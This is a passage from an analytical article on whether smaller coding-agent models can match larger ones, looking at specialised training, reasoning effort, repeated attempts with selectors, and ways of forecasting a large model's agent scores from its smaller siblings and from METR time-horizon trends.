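| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16.7 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| Mini-Coder, 4B | 18.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 3.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Peng and colleagues say that SWE-Spot outperforms open models up to eight times its size. The largest of these is Meta's CWM. SWE-Spot leads it by only 1.2 points overall, and a lead of about 4 points would be needed for significance. CWM is also ahead at fixing issues. It would be fairer to say that SWE-Spot matches CWM, which is still impressive given the difference in size. SWE-Spot's 5.5-point lead over Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B is significant, but that model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than SWE-Spot does.

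The better evidence for specialising comes from comparing models of the same size. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 runs from many projects, and it fixed 14.9% of the issues, while the specialists fixed 19.3%. On Django alone, it fixed 17.5% and the specialists fixed 24.3%.

Knowing where to look explains only part of the specialist's advantage. When Peng and colleagues gave the broadly trained model the correct files and functions for the Django issues, its score rose only to 19.2%, 5 points below the specialist's score without those locations. The specialist didn't benefit from being given the locations. It seems to have learned both where things are in Django and how to change them. Correct locations alone also did not make Qwen3-4B good at repair in the CodeScout experiment.

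However, the Django specialist did worse on other projects. It fixed 9.4% of the issues in Matplotlib, a charting library, compared with 19.8% for the Matplotlib specialist. In SymPy, a mathematics library, it fixed 9.1%, compared with 25.8% for the SymPy specialist and 21.2% for the broadly trained model. These percentages imply test sets of only about 32 Matplotlib issues and 22 SymPy issues, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. A company with many projects would need a model for each, or one trained on several. A single model trained on all three projects did as well overall as the three specialists, but it fixed only 11.5% of the Matplotlib issues.

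Nobody has yet given a larger model the same specialised training, and Peng and colleagues leave this for future work. A 32B specialist might beat the 4B one by as much as the 32B beats the 7B in the broader recipes. Or it might gain less from the training, because a larger model can already work out more about an unfamiliar project during a task.

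## A smaller model with more tokens or more attempts

Besides training a small model before it is used, a developer can spend more computation on each task. The model can reason more or take more steps in a single attempt, or it can make several attempts and have a selector, often another language model, pick the one to submit. Both methods add to the cost of every task, so a small model with extra computation has to be compared with a larger model from the same family on cost as well as score.

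### Finding bugs that nobody has reported

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and fix bugs without being told what or where they are. The agent receives a project's code and has to fix as many bugs as it can. Lieret and colleagues collected bugs that the developers of 100 open-source projects had eventually fixed, then chose an old version of each project in which many of those bugs existed at once. This gave them 4,068 bugs in 22 programming languages. They kept only bugs that an agent could recognise from the project itself, for instance because a function doesn't do what its documentation says it does. As in SWE-bench, a fix counts if it passes hidden tests.

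They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, two of them at more than one effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. The last column below shows each model's total cost divided by the number of bugs it fixed.

| Model and effort setting | Bugs fixed (%) | Output tokens per project | Cost per project ($) | Cost per fixed bug ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.7 | 105,000 | 72.30 | 38 |
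| GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | 1.5 | 47,000 | 3.57 | 5.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | 2.5 | 61,000 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.4 | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, default | 0.5 | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, high | 0.5 | 41,000 | 1.22 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 1.3 | 193,000 | 53.63 | 101 |
| Kimi K3, max | 0.6 | 153,000 | 24.51 | 100 |
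| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, default | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 1.50 |

At xhigh, each turn costs about 31 cents with Sol, 5 cents with Terra and 1 cent with Luna, so Sol is presumably the largest of the GPT-5.6 models and Luna the smallest.

The three Luna rows use the same model, so they show the effect of effort alone. Raising effort from the default to xhigh multiplies Luna's output tokens by about 15 and the number of bugs it fixes by five.

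Comparing the three models at xhigh isolates size less cleanly, because models in the same family can do very different amounts of work at the same effort setting. Luna fixes more bugs than Terra, and it does better in about 35 projects and worse in 11, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Terra stopped much sooner, after an average of 76 turns to Luna's 204. Neither model came near the limits of 1,000 steps and 12 hours, and every run ended because the agent submitted its work. The difference in the amount of work probably explains much of Luna's lead.

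Lieret and colleagues find that the number of bugs fixed rises with output tokens, "especially within a model family". The five GPT-5.6 rows rank in the same order by output tokens as by bugs fixed. The pattern does not hold across companies, since Opus 5 produced the most output tokens but fixed only 1.3% of the bugs.

Within GPT-5.6, Sol is larger than Luna and also used more tokens, but a rough calculation can separate the two effects. From high to xhigh effort, Luna's token use tripled and the number of bugs it fixed rose by a factor of 1.8. If that trend continued up to Sol's 105,000 tokens, Luna would fix about 3.3% of the bugs. The extra tokens would then explain roughly a third of Sol's lead, and the rest would come from other differences between the models, including size. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, so the true share could be quite different.

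How the work is divided also affects the gap between models. On 20 of the projects, Lieret and colleagues gave the agents the original bug reports and the lines to change. When each agent had to handle a whole project in one run, Sol fixed 78.1% of the bugs and Luna 43.8%. With a separate run for each bug, Sol fixed 87.3% and Luna 82.9%. The gap shrank from 34 points to 4, so Luna's difficulty here came mostly from keeping track of many bugs at once rather than from repairing each one.

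### What the extra bugs cost

Sol's average cost per fixed bug is 17 times that of Luna at xhigh. This average can be misleading, though, because a model can lower it by fixing a few easy bugs and stopping. Luna at its default setting has the lowest cost in the table but misses 99.5% of the bugs.

The cost of each additional bug fixed is a more useful measure. Moving Luna from high to xhigh fixes about 45 more bugs for an extra $196, or $4.40 each. Moving from Luna at xhigh to Sol fixes about 90 more for an extra $7,000, or $78 each. Whether a fix is worth $78 depends on the bug, but a developer would normally want to raise Luna to xhigh before switching to Sol.

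Output tokens understate the cost of longer work. From high to xhigh, Luna's output tripled but its cost rose eightfold, probably because an agent reprocesses its growing history at every turn. The prices also leave out the time people spend checking the changes. Language-model judges counted around 4,000 attempted fixes in Sol's patches, of which the hidden tests credited about 190. Someone still has to review the others, though some may be sound fixes for bugs outside the benchmark.

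On the five projects with the most bugs, one Luna run at xhigh fixed 1.6% of the bugs. Ten runs, each starting from the previous run's code, brought the total to 3.5%, compared with 2.1% for a single Sol run. At the average prices above, ten Luna runs cost $22 and one Sol run $72. The 1.4-point difference is at most 17 bugs, which is close to sampling error, so the safer conclusion is that ten Luna runs at least matched one Sol run for less than a third of the price.

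Ten runs in sequence at Luna's default setting were less effective than one run at xhigh. They reached only 0.9%, even though ten default runs produce about two thirds as many tokens as one xhigh run.

### Effort, size and selection in GPT-OSS

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models allow a cleaner comparison, because their sizes are public. The 20B has 3.6 billion active parameters and the 120B has 5.1 billion. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, ran both on SWE-bench Verified at three effort settings, with four attempts per task. These are the resolve rates in percent:

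| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, one attempt at random | 31.8 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| 120B, one attempt at random | 38.7 | 50.6 | 57.2 |
| 20B, selector's choice of four | 34.1 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| 120B, selector's choice of four | 41.2 | 53.5 | 61.2 |
| 20B, at least one of four correct | 48.4 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| 120B, at least one of four correct | 53.3 | 66.6 | 71.5 |

A smaller model can outperform a larger one when run at higher effort. The 20B at medium effort scores 7 points higher than the 120B at low effort, which is more than sampling error would explain. But raising effort from medium to high adds nothing to the 20B's score, while it adds almost 7 points to the 120B's. One likely reason is that a fifth of the 20B's high-effort attempts ended without a patch, compared with a twentieth at medium effort.

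The selector compares which experts the model used while processing each patch and submits the patch that most resembles the others. Comparing the text of the patches worked about as well. The selector raises both models' scores by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changes. At high effort, the 20B with four attempts and a selector still scores 6 points lower than the 120B with one attempt.

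The last two rows show how much a better selector could add. In four attempts at high effort, the 20B produces at least one correct patch on 62% of tasks, more than the 120B solves in a single attempt. The smaller model would therefore come out ahead if the selector always picked a correct patch when there was one.

These four attempts also used far more computation than four ordinary runs, because the model generated 16 possible actions at every step and the system chose one.

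### Thirty-two attempts and a scoring model

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trains a better selector and gives it more attempts to choose from. The selector is a scoring model with 30 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active. It reads the record of each attempt along with the patch and estimates the probability that the attempt resolved the issue. The attempt with the highest score becomes the submission.

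The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Flash, which has about 30 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3-Coder Max. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs per model.

| | Flash (%) | Max (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6 | 67.0 | 15.4 |
| Best-scored of 32 attempts | 62.0 | 74.6 | 12.6 |

Selection raises the smaller model's score by slightly more points, but it narrows the gap by only 2.8 points, which is well within sampling error. The ratio of the two models' odds of success also barely changes, from 1.9 to 1.8. The method therefore improves both models but does little to help Flash catch up with Max. Flash with 32 attempts still scores 5 points below Max with one, although that gap is just within sampling error.

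Shum and colleagues don't give a dollar price, but 32 attempts cost about 32 times as much as one, plus the scoring. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder models have 3 billion and 35 billion active parameters. If Flash and Max have the same active parameter counts, Max needs about 12 times as much arithmetic per token. 32 Flash attempts would then take more than twice the arithmetic of one Max attempt of the same length, so a single Max run would be the better choice. Training the scoring model also took about 20 hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips.

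A model can also select among its own attempts. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes agents that work in parallel, after which the same model scores the results and picks one. This avoids training a separate scorer, but the extra attempts still take compute.

### A 32B model against DeepSeek-R1

In *Thinking Longer, Not Larger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that computation can replace model size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason at length, and it resolved 37.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. With a budget of eight attempts, it resolved 46.0%, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 41.2% in the same framework.

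The two models come from different families, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of size within a family. The 32B model was also trained on reasoning that R1 wrote. With eight attempts, the 32B model roughly matched R1, since its 4.8-point lead is within sampling error. With only one attempt, it scored lower than R1.

Ma and colleagues narrowed the candidates at each stage of the eight attempts instead of choosing among eight complete runs at the end. They had the model propose several sets of relevant files, kept the most promising, and did the same for the faulty locations. They then ran tests on the resulting patches and used a scoring model to break ties. Discarding weak candidates early avoids using compute on repairs to the wrong file.

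Longer reasoning seems to have improved repair more than localisation. When Ma and colleagues trained the 32B model on shorter reasoning, it resolved 28.8% of the tasks, 8.8 points less than the version trained on longer reasoning, but it found the right files and functions only about 3 points less often. The shorter reasoning came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the longer from R1, so the difference may not be due to length alone.

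By 2026 standards, 46% is a low score. Better training data has since raised the same base model's score to 62.2% in one attempt, and Shum and colleagues list 57.8% for a later version of R1. The smaller model still has the advantage of needing less memory. When compressed, a 32B model needs about 21 gigabytes and fits on a single consumer graphics card, while a 671B model needs more than 400. A company that can't send its code to an outside service may have no larger model available, but it can run extra attempts one after another on the hardware it has.

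### When extra attempts don't help

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what a selector can achieve. Suppose that each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, and that the selector accepts a correct patch with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. It submits an accepted patch at random, or nothing if it accepts none. After N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct patch is

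S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, S approaches a/s, the share of accepted patches that are correct, and no number of attempts can raise it further.

Take a selector that accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, a smaller model with p = 0.3 and a larger one with p = 0.5:

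| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, at least one correct | 30% | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Smaller model, correct patch submitted | 27% | 58% | 65% | 66% |
| Larger model, correct patch submitted | 45% | 78% | 82% | 82% |

Four attempts are enough for the smaller model to outperform one attempt by the larger model, but it can never match the larger model if both use the selector. With a single attempt, the selector can only lower the resolve rate, because it can reject a correct patch but has no other patch to choose. Iyengar found this in real data from SWE-bench Verified, where filtering one attempt per task lowered an agent's resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

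More attempts don't help on a task that a model has no chance of solving. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems that Iyengar examined, though faulty tests may be to blame for some of them. Extra attempts also help less than the average success rate suggests when tasks vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B succeeds in 27% of its attempts on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

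A selector that can't tell good patches from bad ones wastes the attempts. Shum and colleagues gave four older selectors the same 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and three of them chose patches that did worse than a single attempt. Scoring models they trained on too few examples could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the selector choose wrongly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined a scoring method on 36 terminal tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The median gap in scores was only 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02.

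A selector's error rate can also change with the size of the model it checks. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave to mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed the 70B's wrong answers more often than the 8B's. The difference disappeared when the pass mark was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who switches model sizes should therefore recalibrate the selector before comparing the two sizes.

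## Predicting a large model's agent scores from its smaller siblings

A developer that has trained the small models in a family would like to know how well the large one will work as an agent before paying to train it. Scaling laws predict a larger model's training loss fairly well, but predicting its agent scores also requires relating training to task performance. One family rarely has more than five sizes, which is too few to fit that relationship reliably. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore proposes pooling existing models from many families.

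### From training compute to a task score

The method first compresses many benchmark scores into a few capability measures. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture how the models differ. Each capability S is such a sum:

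S = γ₁B₁ + γ₂B₂ + … + γ₈B₈

B₁ to B₈ are a model's scores on the eight tests, and the weights γ are the same for every model. The first capability is roughly an average of all eight scores and explains nearly 80% of the variation between models. A second, which emphasises mathematics and coding, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, bring the total to about 97%.

The second step links each capability to training compute, C:

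S = θ log C + ν

Each family has its own constants θ and ν, so some families gain more than others from the same increase in compute. Within most families, this line accounts for over 90% of the variation in the first capability. Ruan and colleagues estimate C as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. D can differ within a family. Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-32B on 4 trillion tokens and the 72B on 3 trillion, so the 72B has 2.25 times the parameters but only 1.7 times the compute.

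The last step turns the capabilities into a task score, Y, through an S-shaped curve that all families share:

Y = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The curve keeps the score between 0 and 1 and is steepest in the middle.

Two examples from the collected scores show why the method needs family constants and more than one capability. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scores 30.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Qwen1.5-0.5B scores 39.4%. When Meta trained Llama 2 7B further on code to make Code Llama 7B, its HumanEval score rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, about level with Llama 2 70B (29.9%), but its MMLU score fell from 43.8% to 31.1%.

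This invented example has two families and a single capability, S. All models train on the same number of tokens, so ten times the parameters means ten times the compute. Each tenfold increase adds 1 to S in family A and 0.6 in family B. The task score is σ(2S − 4).

| Invented figures | 0.4B | 4B | 40B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, capability S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Family A, task score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
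| Family B, capability S | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Family B, task score | 2% | 6% | 17% | 40% |

The two families are 6 points apart at 4B and 33 points apart at 40B, so a small error in the estimated slope can cause a large error in a forecast from the small models. If family A's developer estimated the slope at 0.9 instead of 1, the forecast for the 40B model would be 40% instead of 50%. That 10-point error is larger than many real gaps between siblings on SWE-bench Verified.

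### The test on GPT-4 and Claude 2

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They used 27 models that already had published results on these benchmarks, from small open models such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4. For each benchmark, they held out the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest.

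Ruan and colleagues describe their predictions of AgentBench and AgentBoard scores as accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower than the held-out models. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and mathematics for AgentBoard.

The results on held-out models are encouraging but limited evidence. GPT-4 was also far ahead of most of the fitted models on the standard tests, scoring at least 87% on HumanEval against 32% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, so almost any rising curve would have ranked it near the top. Testing two or three held-out models can show that the curve doesn't go badly wrong just above the fitted range, but not how large its typical error is or whether it would correctly rank two siblings a few points apart.

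The test also skipped the second step, which is to extrapolate the large model's capabilities from its smaller siblings. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published the training compute of these models, so Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on the standard tests. A developer has no such scores for a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to extrapolate the capabilities, and any error would carry over to the predicted agent score.

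In some of the other experiments, on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, the capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did, and model size was the worst predictor. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is a stricter test than holding out existing models, but the published checks cover knowledge, language and reasoning tasks, not agent tasks.

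The weakest assumption in a forecast within a family is that all siblings turn compute into capability at the same rate. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false and that contamination could distort the scores. In FronTalk, Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points higher than the 27B at building a page from one prompt, which a forecast cannot predict if it assumes that scores rise with size.

### Whether the capabilities are just size

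Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions whether the capability measures have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Kearns argues that size affects almost every benchmark score, so the first capability measure is a proxy for size. Ruan and colleagues count the close fit between this measure and compute in the method's favour, but on Kearns's view it is a sign that the measure hasn't isolated an ability.

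A measure that stands in for model size can still forecast scores well if size continues to have the same effect. But developers can't use it to explain why a larger sibling repairs code better, or to tell when the usual effect of size is about to fail.

Kearns's second objection also matters for forecasting. Principal component analysis explains as much of the variation in scores as possible, including variation from wrong answer keys, contamination and chance. The resulting capabilities can overfit the original benchmarks and predict new ones less well.

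Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which size is one influence on a model's capabilities, and those capabilities produce its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did, and the dominant component that tracked size disappeared. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems, so the improvement may not extend to agents.

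### Later forecasts

Schaeffer (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, comes closer to a forecast from smaller siblings. Schaeffer used models trained with less compute to predict how often the model trained with the most compute would solve a problem within a given number of attempts. One formula used training compute, another used parameters and tokens, and a third used the probability each model assigned to a correct reference solution. All three predicted about equally well.

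The formulas differed in how small the models used for prediction could be. The constants in the first two were stable only over the top 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30 to 300, while the third formula's were stable over about five orders. If siblings train on the same number of tokens, a 1B model uses a hundredth of the compute of a 100B model, so it may be too small to help much with a forecast based on compute. The formulas predict performance on written solutions, but an agent's score also depends on its framework.

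In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predict SWE-bench scores from test questions that cost little to run, without using model size or compute. They selected 100 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, fitted a formula to 13 models' results and predicted the score of a 14th, repeating this with each model held out in turn. All the agent scores came from OpenHands, so differences between agent frameworks don't affect the comparison.

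| Benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |

The error on Verified makes the predictions look better than they are, because the 14 models seem to have had similar scores. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.61. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, guessing the mean score of the other models would have missed by less than 3 points on average. Many of the held-out models also had a close relative among the other 13. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were both in the set, for example, which probably made each easier to predict.

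Questions can predict agent scores well without testing the same skill. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only repairs, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict its scores involve images and only 7 involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between models. HumanEval was one of the best predictors of agent scores in 2024, but two years later similar questions had little predictive value. A formula fitted to one generation of models can therefore go out of date quickly, and Song and colleagues recommend refitting it regularly.

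Fine-tuning can also make a forecast from smaller siblings inaccurate. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised an 8B model's score on SWE-bench Verified more than a 32B model's, though the 32B scored higher afterward. In *SWE-Dev*, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that additional training data helped the 32B more than the 7B.

### A size series for web research

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared tool use across model sizes. They trained Qwen3 models on large amounts of synthetic agent data and then fine-tuned them to search the web, read pages and run code. The resulting system, AgentFounder, answers hard research questions, which, like coding tasks, require many steps and tool calls. Average accuracy was 20.4% at 1B, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B-A3B.

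With three sizes, we can try forecasting the largest from the other two. Accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling from 1B to 4B. Extending that straight line gives a different answer for each way of counting the largest model's parameters:

| Size used for the 30B-A3B | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (30B) | 51% | 48.9% |
| Geometric mean of total and active (9.5B) | 40% | 48.9% |
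| Active parameters (3B) | 30% | 48.9% |

Total parameters give the best forecast, as they usually did for Qwen3.5's agent scores, but the close match is partly luck. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would forecast 55%. The smallest model's size, 1B, is presumably rounded, because the published Qwen3 family has a 0.6B and a 1.7B model but no 1B. The straight line would forecast 46% if that model were the 0.6B and 62% if it were the 1.7B.

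Training mattered more than size in this study. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the standard Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 35.9% and Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 45.6%. The 30B-A3B base model scored 71.8% after fine-tuning on research runs, and 72.8% when it was trained on the synthetic agent data first. A forecast based on the standard models' sizes would have missed most of that gain.

### Why METR's trend is not a return to size

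The best-known trend in agent ability follows release dates instead of size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as

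P(success) = σ(b(log h − log t))

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth on METR's tasks has since sped up to about tenfold per year, a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

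The speed of the trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less certain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The trend also applies mainly to work that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, a more open-ended task in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

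The trend, however reliable, doesn't show how much of the growth came from larger models. A new release may have more parameters, better data, a different training method and different agent software, and the horizon reflects their combined effect. METR, for example, modified its framework slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Without published parameter counts, nobody outside the leading companies can statistically isolate the effect of size.

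Some evidence suggests that much of the recent growth came from training methods. Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so works especially well for code and mathematics. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had produced no very large jumps. This is only indirect evidence about size, because a bigger run doesn't necessarily mean a bigger model. The open recipes for Qwen2.5-Coder provide more direct evidence, since their scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 42 points in 16 months with no change in model size.

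Measuring how much size lengthens a model's time horizon would require horizons for siblings that a company trained the same way and released together, all run in the same framework. At the current rate, horizons double every 3.6 months, so a gap that long between two siblings' releases would hide a twofold advantage for the older one or create one for the newer.
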